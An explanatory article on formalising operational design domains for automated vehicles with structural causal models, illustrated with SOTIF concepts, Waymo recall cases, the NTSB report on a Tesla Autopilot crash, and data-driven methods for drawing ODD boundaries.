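# Using causal models to formalise operational design domains for autonomous vehicles and robots

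## What are an operational design domain and a structural causal model?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which engineers have designed an automated vehicle or robot to operate, including the roads, weather, light, speeds and traffic. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of variables together with equations that state how each variable depends on its direct causes. ODDs come from vehicle engineering, and SCMs from statistics and computer science. Several research groups propose writing the ODD as an SCM, so that engineers can use it to work out how conditions affect each other and safety, as well as which conditions are allowed. Most of the published work consists of proposals and illustrative examples, with little evidence from vehicles in service.

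### The operational design domain

*J3016* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels and gives the usual definition of an ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

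The ODD matters most for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. At Level 3 on SAE's scale, a human must be ready to take over when the ADS signals. At Level 4, the ADS can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help. Systems at both levels have a limited ODD. A Level 5 system would have no such limits and could drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could.

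A city shuttle is a good everyday example. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2020), whose members included Ford, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit, published an example ODD description for a vehicle confined to mapped streets in downtown Detroit. Each row below is an ODD attribute, which is a single condition the ODD describes. The values are illustrative and don't describe an actual product.

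| ODD attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Streets | Downtown Detroit, within a mapped boundary | The area around the police and public safety departments |
| Sun | At or above the horizon | |
| Precipitation | Light rain or light snow, provided the road surface stays within its own limits | |
| Road surface | Wet or dry | Standing water, snow cover |
| Speed | Up to 35 mph | |
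| Wind | Up to 31 mph | |
| Lane width | 12 feet or more | |
| Connectivity | Cellular connection required | |

The conditions in the rows apply jointly. According to SAE International, a feature operates as designed only when all the variables that define its ODD meet their criteria. A shuttle driving at 30 mph at noon in light rain is still outside its ODD if it is one street beyond the boundary. Each feature has a single ODD, however many variables define it, so it would be wrong to speak of a separate rain ODD and speed ODD.

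Unlike the other rows, the precipitation row has a condition attached, which is that light rain is acceptable only while the road surface stays within limits. Whoever drafts such a row knows that rain puts water on roads, but the table has no place to record how much rain, over how long, leaves standing water. AVSC makes a related point about the term "moderate rain" in an ODD description. The term is a proxy for the effects of rain, including how far it obscures the sensors and what that does to the whole system in combination with other variables. A developer who uses it need not mean that the vehicle measures rainfall.

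An ODD describes the conditions a system is designed to operate in, whereas its operational domain is the conditions it may actually meet where it is deployed, whether or not they fall inside the ODD. For example, night and snow both occur in downtown Detroit, so they belong to the shuttle's operational domain even though they are outside its ODD. Usage varies. BSI (2023), the British standards body, follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in calling these deployment conditions the "target operational domain". Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, uses "operational domain" for the whole space of possible attribute values, with the ODD as a subset of it. He wrote the paper partly out of frustration that SAE's definition doesn't state how the two concepts are related.

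An ODD exit is the moment when actual conditions leave the ODD. Identifying this moment can take judgement. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by using its map and the vehicle ahead, but when they later fade for longer, it prompts the human to take over. The brief lapse need not count as an exit, since the ADS determines when a change in conditions calls for the fallback.

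Several parties use the ODD for different purposes. The manufacturer sets it, usually to match what the technology can do, though SAE notes that business considerations such as revenue and risk management can also influence the choice. Testers use it to decide which situations to try. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from ASAM, an association that writes data standards for vehicle development, contrasts a shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system restricted to dry, four-lane divided roads. The two would face quite different scenarios. Regulators, insurers and local governments need to know what a deployment will involve, and ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the international standard on ODD descriptions, lists them all among its intended users. They depend heavily on the manufacturer's account because, as AVSC points out, no third party can establish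 a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it.

The vehicle also needs its ODD, because features at SAE Levels 3 and 4 monitor and enforce their own limits while engaged. Those limits must therefore be conditions the vehicle can detect or infer, directly or from information sent by a fleet operations centre. A phrase such as "fair weather" may be clear enough for a passenger but useless to the software.

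### Safety cases and SOTIF

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It starts from a broad claim ("the shuttle is acceptably safe on its downtown routes") and breaks it into narrower claims until each can be supported by test results, analyses or operating records. For an automated vehicle, the ODD supplies much of the context. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human or by achieving a minimal risk condition such as a stop at the roadside. If they cannot show enough safety within the conditions, they may have to narrow them. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well the conditions are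 described. For example, whether a thousand faultless trips on dry roads support a claim about damp roads depends on how damp affects the brakes and sensors.

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of the standard ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without any component fault. Faults, such as a dead sensor or a short circuit, fall under a separate standard, ISO 26262. A SOTIF analysis starts from a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of specification or performance that can lead to a hazard. Suppose the shuttle's camera software recognises pedestrians poorly when the contrast is low. On most days nobody would notice. A triggering condition is a condition in the environment that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour, such as low sun reflecting off a wet street. The software then misses a person on the crossing and the shuttle does not brake, which causes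 harm if the person is in its path and cannot get clear. An insufficiency of specification could lead to harm in the same way, for instance if nobody had specified what the shuttle should do when a police officer waves it through a red light. Engineers can respond by improving the function or by restricting the ODD, here perhaps by excluding the combination of low sun and wet roads, since either alone might be harmless.

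### Structural causal models

SOTIF analysis is full of causal language: a condition triggers a behaviour, which leads to harm. Structural causal models give such statements a mathematical form. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with them, defines an SCM as a triple M = ⟨U, V, F⟩, where

- U is a set of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- V is a set of endogenous variables V_1, …, V_n, whose values the model determines;
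- F is a set of functions f_1, …, f_n, one for each endogenous variable.

Each function fixes the value of its variable by an equation

v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)

in which pa_i stands for the values of the variable's "parents", the other endogenous variables that directly cause it, and u_i for the outside factors that bear on it. Pearl also requires that the equations as a whole have a unique solution: once every exogenous value is given, every endogenous value follows.

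Take a chain of three variables: rain, the friction between tyre and road, and the distance the shuttle needs to stop. To keep speed out of it, suppose that the shuttle always brakes from the same speed. The equations are

rain = f_1(u_1)

friction = f_2(rain, u_2)

stopping distance = f_3(friction, u_3)

Rain has no parent among the three variables, so its value depends only on the weather. The term u_2 covers everything else that affects friction, such as spilt oil, worn tread or the texture of the asphalt. The term u_3 covers the load on board, the state of the brakes and the slope of the street. The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. For example, lower friction lengthens the stopping distance, but worn brakes that lengthen the stopping distance do not make the road slippery.

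The causal graph is the diagram of these dependencies, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect:

rain → friction → stopping distance

A missing arrow is also a claim, and often a stronger one than an arrow. Here, no arrow runs directly from rain to stopping distance, so the modeller is assuming that rain affects stopping distance only through friction. An engineer who thinks that rain also cools or wets the brakes can see which assumption to dispute.

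Probability enters through the exogenous variables. Nobody knows tomorrow's rain or the exact state of the brakes, so the modeller assigns U a probability distribution, and the equations carry it through to the endogenous variables. If the graph has no loops and the outside factors for different variables are independent of one another, the joint distribution of all the variables X = (x_1, …, x_n) breaks into a product with one factor for each:

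P(X) = ∏ P(x_i | pa_i)

For the chain this gives

P(rain, friction, distance) = P(rain) × P(friction | rain) × P(distance | friction)

The last factor omits rain because, once the friction is known, information about the rain does not improve a forecast of the stopping distance. The saving is small with three variables, but with thirty ODD attributes it can determine whether anyone can fill in the model. Experts or data need to supply only how each variable responds to its own few parents, rather than a probability for every combination of all thirty.

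The same product defines a Bayesian network, a directed graph with conditional probabilities attached. The difference lies in what the arrows have to mean. In a Bayesian network they need not stand for causes. Turn the chain round, so that it runs from stopping distance to friction to rain, and write

P(distance) × P(friction | distance) × P(rain | friction)

With suitable conditional probabilities, this product gives the same joint distribution as before. The reversed graph is therefore a correct Bayesian network, and it would work well for guessing from a long skid whether it had been raining, but it has the causes backwards. Passively recorded data on these three variables alone could not distinguish the two graphs, however much we collected, because both imply the same distribution. The direction of the arrows has to come from another source, such as physics or an experiment.

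A causal Bayesian network is halfway between an ordinary Bayesian network and an SCM. It keeps the conditional probabilities and requires the arrows to represent causes. An SCM goes further by giving every variable an equation with explicit outside factors. Whether the extra detail is necessary depends on the question.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions by whether a person would have to see, do or imagine something to answer them. These three kinds are called association, intervention and counterfactual.

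Seeing means learning about one variable by observing another. For example, an engineer might pick out the stops on slippery road from the shuttle's braking records and look at the distribution of stopping distances, written P(distance | friction = low). We can infer effects from causes, along the arrows, and causes from effects, against them. Observing low friction makes a long stop more probable, and also makes it more probable that rain has fallen. A Bayesian network is enough for all questions of this kind.

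Doing means setting a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes do(X = x). Suppose a test crew lays a slippery surface on a track. In the model, the equation for friction gives way to the constant "low", and the arrow from rain to friction disappears. Everything else stays as it was. The factor P(friction | rain) drops out of the product, leaving

P(rain, distance | do(friction = low)) = P(rain) × P(distance | friction = low)

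The stopping distance still changes because its own equation is untouched. The probability of rain stays the same, since coating a test track doesn't cause rain, although simply observing a slippery road would be evidence of rain. In the reversed graph, the arrows run from friction to rain, which wrongly implies that coating the track would change the probability of rain.

In the bare chain, records of slippery stops and deliberate tests on a slippery surface would show the same spread of stopping distances. They can differ when there is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes their observed association differ from the causal effect. For example, suppose the shuttle's speed is no longer fixed, and it slows down when it rains. Rain then affects stopping distance through both friction and speed, so it is a common cause of friction and stopping distance. In the records, the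 shuttle tends to be moving slowly when the road is slippery, so its stops look shorter than the lack of grip alone would make them. An analyst who estimated the causal effect of friction directly from these records would underestimate it. The error would become apparent if the road were slippery for another reason, such as spilt oil on a sunny day, and the shuttle arrived at full speed.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes the same distinction for safety work in general. Her group at the University of York is developing an SCM-based representation called the structural causal world model (SCWM). In her example, a predictive model may learn that poor visibility is correlated with a higher risk of collision. But those who must justify a vehicle's safety often need to know how safety changes when visibility itself deteriorates, or when the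 sensors become less certain, and they cannot determine this from a correlation alone.

Imagining means working out what would have happened in a particular past case if some variable had been different, which is called a counterfactual. Suppose the shuttle brakes for a crossing on a wet morning and stops just past the line, and we want to know whether it would have stopped in time on a dry road. Pearl's method first uses the morning's records (the rain, the friction, the distance) to infer the outside factors, such as a full load and worn brakes. It then sets friction to its dry value, as an intervention would, and runs the equations again with the same outside factors. If the brakes were bad enough, the result may be that the shuttle would have overrun the line on a dry road too, so the rain was not to blame. When the records leave several combinations of outside factors possible, the result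 is a probability.

An intervention query is more general, covering how the shuttle would stop on a dry surface across all the loads and brake conditions it might have. The counterfactual keeps the particular load and brakes the shuttle had that morning, so it needs the equations with their u terms, whereas an intervention needs only the conditional probabilities of each variable given its parents. Of the three kinds of answer, the counterfactual depends most on the equations being right, because a test crew can check a prediction about an intervention by carrying it out but cannot rerun the same morning.

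The proposal is to describe an ODD with a structural causal model instead of a list. The model's variables would include the ODD attributes and the safety-relevant quantities they affect, such as stopping distance. For example, the Detroit table allows light rain with a proviso about the road surface, while a causal model would contain one equation for how rain changes the surface and another for how the surface affects the shuttle.

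## Why is it hard to say where an autonomous system may operate?

An ODD like the Detroit table is harder to write than it looks. Engineers choose the attributes, set a limit for each, and let the vehicle drive when conditions meet every limit. This works only if they have chosen the right attributes and each limit holds regardless of the other conditions. The vehicle must also be able to tell what conditions it is in, and the roads and software must not have changed since the engineers set the limits.

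Recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, show what can happen when one of these assumptions fails. Waymo filed at least five between December 2025 and November 2026. In practice, such a recall means a software update or a new restriction on where the fleet may drive. It doesn't measure the fleet's overall safety. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the company's own claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

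### Combinations and interactions

Suppose that an ODD description has 20 attributes with four levels each, such as dry, damp, wet and flooded for the road surface. The number of possible combinations is

4^20 = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. At one test a second, trying them all would take about 35,000 years. Many of the combinations never occur, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, and many others make no difference to the vehicle. But somebody has to know which ones to leave out, and a list of limits doesn't contain that knowledge.

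Software testers often cover only pairs of values, choosing tests so that every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. Twenty attributes with four values each form 190 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 3,040. Each test covers 190 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

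Testing every pair of conditions works well if one or two conditions are enough to cause most failures. It can miss a failure that requires three together, such as low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothes. The same 20 attributes give 72,960 combinations of three values. Forty tests contain at most 45,600 of them, so more than a third go untested even when every pair has passed. A pass is also weak evidence about the pair itself. The shuttle may have passed its one test of rain at night because the street was empty, or because it fails in those conditions only once in a hundred attempts.

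Two attributes are enough to cause trouble for a list of limits. The braking distance d of a vehicle moving at speed v is roughly

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Take a shuttle at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) and ignore the short delay before it brakes. The friction values and detection ranges in this table are invented for illustration.

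| Road surface | Clear air: detects a pedestrian at 60 m | Mist: detects a pedestrian at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (μ = 0.7), needs 18 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| Wet (μ = 0.4), needs 31 m | Stops in time | Stops 6 m too late |

The shuttle can cope with a wet road or with mist, but not with both at this speed. If each attribute has one fixed limit, the developer must either exclude all mist or all wet roads, which rules out some safe conditions, or allow both, which permits the dangerous combination. Lowering the speed limit for every trip would also work, but it would slow the service in good weather. A proviso like the one AVSC attached to light rain solves the problem for one pair of attributes, but nobody is likely to write and check provisos for all 190 pairs.

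In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) consider complex interactions between the environment and the state of the system difficult, if not impossible, to predict. They contrast these with obvious triggering conditions, such as the effect of lighting on a camera.

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with no one on board came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, a dangerous combination. Waymo described the event in a defect report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

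Waymo described the defect as a combination of flooding and road speed. On higher-speed roads, its vehicles might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, so it is unclear why road speed mattered. As an interim remedy, it restricted driving at the times and places where a flooded, higher-speed road was more likely, rather than excluding all rain or all 40 mph roads. It applied this restriction to all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the incident.

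### Conditions nobody listed or can measure

Running all 1.1 trillion tests would still cover only the 20 attributes on the list. Public roads are an open context, meaning that no one can list everything a vehicle may meet there.

One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls concerned a police officer directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the car recognised the signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. An ODD description might well include officers directing traffic, but it is much less likely to include an officer who is hidden by passing cars after giving the signal.

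Burton and McDermid use the term "ontological uncertainty" for a model's complete ignorance of something relevant. The system cannot discover such a gap by itself, so they argue that the remedy must come from outside. They also expect some triggering conditions to remain unknown in any system this complex, however long its developers search. ISO 21448 calls for developers to argue that these remaining conditions are acceptably unlikely, but Burton and McDermid point out that it gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for "acceptably unlikely".

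Other conditions are well known but hard to measure, and friction is the standard example. A camera can show that a road is wet, but not how much grip it offers. The most direct evidence comes when the wheels start to slip, which may be too late. Engineers have ways to infer friction while the vehicle is moving, but these only give estimates. Whoever writes the ODD could require "friction of at least 0.5", which is close to what matters for safety, but the vehicle may be unable to check it. They could instead write "no heavy rain", which is easier to check but doesn't rule out slippery roads.

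Flooding presents the same choice, because the water's surface hides its depth. Waymo's interim remedy relied on weather-related controls and changes to its maps. A month later, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood alert, and an unoccupied Waymo got stuck. A rider told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that her taxi first got stuck while trying to pull into a flooded church car park for safety, so even pulling over depended on knowing where the water was.

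Waymo told the newspaper that the storm had been rapid and unpredicted, and that official alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer when asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, a kind of flooding that a weather limit would not exclude, however good the forecasts.

### Roads and software that change

Roadworks can make a permitted road dangerous overnight without changing its road type, so an ODD that specifies only road type is not enough. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the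 May entries happened because its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

The behaviour of other road users changes too. A street that had few cyclists when a developer tested its shuttle there may have hundreds after the city paints a cycle lane.

A vehicle can change while its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from obstructing public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was obstructing the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

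Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the behaviour had appeared only with this release. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Records of correct stops before the release would have been poor evidence of how the cars behaved that autumn, even on the same streets with the same buses.

Waymo distributed a correction in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the violations under investigation occurred after the date Waymo gave for deploying it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

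Developers also change the ODD itself. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in *Advice Letter 0004* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved an expanded ODD on 21 November 2025. Evidence from the old ODD supports a claim about the new one only to the extent that the conditions affecting safety are similar in both, which is hard to judge without knowing what those conditions are.

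### What designers mean and what they write

The school bus fault also involved a conflict between two goals. Waymo wanted its cars to keep out of the way of buses and to wait while children crossed. Most human drivers would know without thinking that waiting comes first, but the software needed an explicit priority, which the correction supplied.

Burton and McDermid, building on earlier work by Burton and colleagues, call this kind of shortfall a semantic gap, "the gap between intended and specified functionality". It arises when what people want from a system, much of it unstated or ambiguous, is more varied than the explicit specification. They trace it to three causes. The first is that the environment is complex and unpredictable, and the second is that the system and its interactions with people and other machines are too. The third is the transfer of decisions from people to software,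 which lacks a person's understanding of what the decision is about.

An older crash shows the gap in an ODD. Just after 6 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, hit the side of a semitrailer crossing the road, killing the car's driver. He had switched on the steering function of Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, 9.9 seconds before the impact, and neither he nor the car braked.

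*Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compares the road where a Tesla crashed with the company's stated limits for Autopilot. According to the owner's manual, Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic. The 5 miles of US 441 around the crash site had 34 side roads and driveways. But the car's firmware applied a much looser condition than the manual, allowing Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

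The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors it identified included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify that manufacturers imposed such limits.

Tesla had argued during another investigation that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system like Autopilot, because the driver must supervise it throughout and decides where it is acceptable to use. The NTSB replied that such systems could already identify the type of road and check whether it was suitable. It had recommended such safeguards after a similar fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016.

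Software could have enforced the rule about limited-access highways by checking a map, but other rules in the manual would be harder to code. For example, the manual advised against using Autopilot in "inclement weather conditions with poor visibility", but the visibility a car needs depends on its speed and the road's grip.

### Drawing the boundary around good results

Restricting the ODD after a failure, as SOTIF analysis allows, can be responsible. But the developer cannot then use the results from the remaining conditions as independent evidence that the system is safe inside its ODD, because those results determined where the boundary went.

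Drawing an operational design domain (ODD) around the places where a vehicle had no failures in testing can be misleading. Suppose that a shuttle has a 1% chance of failing on any trip in each of 50 neighbourhoods, and the developer runs 100 trips in each. The chance of no failures in a given neighbourhood is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 18 neighbourhoods will have none by luck. If the developer draws the ODD around those 18, it can report 1,800 trips without a failure. But the shuttle is no safer there than in the other neighbourhoods, and the next 1,800 trips should include about 18 failures.

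A developer could go further and declare after each new failure that it happened outside the ODD. The claim "safe within its ODD" would then be true by definition, so a regulator would learn nothing from it.

Waymo's freeway problems show why a company needs new evidence when it changes its cars' operating limits. Waymo updated its software in June 2026 and resumed freeway driving. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times, as Rivers reports from the recall documents. On 6 November, according to Tiền Phong, Waymo narrowed the operating limits to make such entries less likely. Three more entries followed on 9 November. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury, according to the company.

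The California DMV barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways two days after the last of these incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the agency, the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. The agency said it would consider lifting the ban once Waymo provided evidence that its vehicles could detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

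A developer can avoid the circle by fixing the boundary first and then counting only trips made afterwards with the same software. The number of trips needed is a question for the safety case. It also helps to have a reason for the boundary that doesn't come from the trip records. In the earlier example, the developer could exclude mist on wet roads at 35 mph because the shuttle needs 31 metres to stop and can detect a pedestrian only up to 25 metres away. An engineer can check both distances separately on a track, even if the shuttle has never failed in those conditions.

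## What do existing ODD descriptions capture, and what do they leave out?

An engineer who has worked out that the shuttle must avoid mist on wet roads at 35 mph still has to write this down in a form that testers, regulators and the vehicle can use. Most published ODD descriptions are lists of attributes with permitted values. Researchers have also proposed logical formulas, models of how conditions relate, boundaries learned from data, and probability models. None of these requires the author to state which conditions cause which others, though some nearly do.

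### Lists of attributes and ranges

BSI's PAS 1883 provides a standard taxonomy of ODD attributes, covering scenery such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements such as traffic. ISO 34503 uses this taxonomy and adds a high-level format for writing definitions. In 2025, ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a machine-readable format. According to ASAM's earlier concept document, *OpenODD*, simulation tools should be able to read and process an ODD description, and every attribute should be measurable.

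An entry in such a list might allow T-junctions and passenger cars. What the cars do at the junction belongs to a scenario, which ASAM treats as separate from the ODD. Here is a short ODD in this style for an imaginary delivery van, with invented values:

| Attribute | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0 to 4 mm per hour |
| Visibility | 50 m or more |
| Speed | 0 to 35 mph |

The list answers a yes-or-no question: are the present conditions inside the ODD? ASAM wants the boundary to be this sharp so that the ADS knows when to start a fallback manoeuvre. If we plot the three attributes on three axes, the ODD is a box. Now suppose that tests have established the van's highest safe speed in four kinds of weather (also invented):

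| Rainfall | Visibility 50 to 100 m | Visibility over 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 mm per hour | 25 mph | 35 mph |
| Over 1 and up to 4 mm per hour | 15 mph | 30 mph |

The ODD permits 35 mph in all four combinations, but that speed is safe in only one. As with the shuttle on wet roads in mist, limits strict enough to remove the unsafe combinations would also exclude some safe ones. No single box matches the safe region, because the safe speed depends on both rainfall and visibility.

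A developer can go beyond a single box. Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* describes an ODD language by Irvine and colleagues that has conditional statements as well as inclusions and exclusions. Four rules in such a language would cover the van. But more attributes would require many more rules, and the rules would give the speed limits without the reasons for them. If the developer fitted tyres with better grip, the rules would not show which limits depended on grip and which on how far the van could see.

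Connected Places Catapult, a British transport innovation centre, ran into the problem of combined conditions while building a searchable database of test scenarios. Its *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) gives the example of a "priority junction where speed limit > 40mph". Listing junction types and speed limits separately doesn't show which ones occur at the same place. The document identifies the need to express such combinations but doesn't provide a way to do so.

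A geofence defines the ODD on a map by drawing a boundary around permitted roads, but it contains no information about weather or roadworks. A rule against rural roads at night would need one geofence for day and another for night. The roads inside a geofence can also change, so Connected Places Catapult recommends that the ODD state which changes to the network are acceptable.

Developers can describe weather by its physical properties, such as raindrop size and the amount of rain, or by an effect, such as visibility. Physical properties relate more directly to what happens to the vehicle, but forecasts and historical records often lack the necessary detail. Visibility is easier to understand, but the same weather can affect a camera and a radar differently.

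These lists also need a way to handle conditions they leave out. ASAM accepts PAS 1883's point that no attribute list can be exhaustive, and asks for completeness relative to the chosen vocabulary, meaning that every attribute in it has a boundary. A default rule can fill the gaps. A permissive rule lets the van drive through smoke if no row mentions it, while a restrictive rule puts smoke outside the ODD unless a row allows it. The restrictive rule is more cautious, but it can't help with a hazard that is missing from the vocabulary.

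### Sets and logic

Shakeri gives these lists a mathematical form. Each attribute A_i has a data type D_i, the set of values it can take. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations of values:

OD = D_1 × D_2 × … × D_n

In his example, road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and pedestrians are either present or absent, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. Adding speed as a real number makes the set infinite. Nobody can list an infinite set, so the developer writes a finite specification:

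Spec = (road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrians = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Leaving out Shakeri's notation for time and place, the ODD is the set of combinations that satisfy the specification:

ODD = {x ∈ OD | Spec(x) = true}

To monitor its ODD, the vehicle measures current conditions and checks whether they satisfy Spec. Separating the ODD from its specification also lets engineers ask whether two differently worded specifications describe the same ODD. Shakeri argues that PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 are misnamed as ODD taxonomies, since they classify attributes of the operational domain. An ODD belongs to a particular system and changes whenever designers change that system's sensors.

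Writing an ODD as a formula exposes small discrepancies that prose can hide. Shakeri's verbal version of this ODD allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula requires a speed below 60, so only the verbal version includes a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h.

Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but his grammar, which has "not" (¬) as well as "and", can already express simple ones. The van's limit of 30 mph when rainfall exceeds 1 mm per hour becomes

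¬(rainfall > 1 ∧ speed > 30)

Each basic statement compares an attribute with a fixed value, though, so the grammar can't express a speed limit calculated from visibility, which a developer would have to approximate in steps. The grammar also can't express a duration, as in "lane lines missing for more than five seconds".

A set can have any shape, so this approach can in principle describe the van's safe region exactly, but only if someone already knows that region. The operational domain also includes every combination of values equally, so heavy snow at 30 °C counts as much as drizzle at 10 °C.

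### Relations between conditions

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them, so it can rule out combinations such as snow at 30 °C. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which gives the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters influence each other. For example, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. They consider many such connections almost impossible to define in advance, especially those involving complex processes such as weather.

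*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adapts the idea to railways by building an ontology for automatic trains. The space close to the track matters most to a train, so the paper describes a signal's position by its distance along the track, its distance to the left or right, and its height. It divides each distance into classes such as "short" and "long". Every situation then falls into exactly one combination of classes, which serves as an abstract test case, for example a signal of a certain type and state that is far ahead and close to the track.

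Logical rules remove impossible or irrelevant cases. Wiesbrock excludes snow in warm weather, and Rabe excludes a car crossing a two-lane highway. But Wiesbrock points out that a conventional ontology cannot express the tendency for summer to be warmer than winter, because it has many exceptions.

A relation may also leave out which parameter depends on which. Christensen and colleagues represent each relation as the set of parameter values that satisfy it. For the turning car, this would be every pair of speed and radius it can manage. The set is the same whether speed limits how sharply the car can turn or the bend limits how fast it can go. The vehicle can check whether a given pair is allowed without this information, but an engineer needs it to predict what will happen if the car slows down.

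### Boundaries learned from data

If experts can't write down the relations, developers may be able to infer the ODD's boundary from records, as Christensen and colleagues do for an aviation system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the term ODD to any AI-based system and, by extension, to a single machine-learning component, so a collision-avoidance function can have its own ODD.

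Their method places a smooth bump around each recorded set of conditions x_i, which they call an anchor point. The bump's height at some other set of conditions x is

α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i))

This equals 1 at the anchor point and falls towards 0 further away. The matrix Σ_i controls how quickly it falls. The method sets it from the distances between neighbouring points, so bumps are wide where data are dense and narrow around isolated points. It then combines the N bumps into one score:

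α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Conditions count as inside the ODD when the score reaches a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer sets aside some of the records and decides what share of similar future records the method may wrongly exclude. The developer can also supply examples known to lie outside the ODD, and the method shrinks the bumps until these examples score below a chosen limit.

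Christensen and colleagues tested this on preliminary vertical and horizontal components of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that is still under development. The ODDs of both components were already known, which allowed a direct comparison. They used 622,110 anchor points for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal, then checked a million sample conditions for each.

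| | Vertical component | Horizontal component |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision: share of accepted samples that belonged inside | over 99% | over 99% |
| Recall: share of samples belonging inside that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The recall figures are for a threshold that allows the method to wrongly exclude up to 10% of future records. Recall is still low because this limit applies to conditions like those in the records, and the records didn't cover large parts of the known ODD.

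The method did much better than a convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows or holes that encloses all the data. Like the van's box, a hull can enclose bad combinations that lie between good ones. In one test, the researchers marked part of the vertical component's data as forbidden. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of new points from this region, while the bump method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once it had examples of the forbidden conditions. The method had more difficulty with many attributes and few data. In an artificial test with five parameters, the region it found at a fixed threshold with the standard bump widths overlapped the true one by less than 3%.

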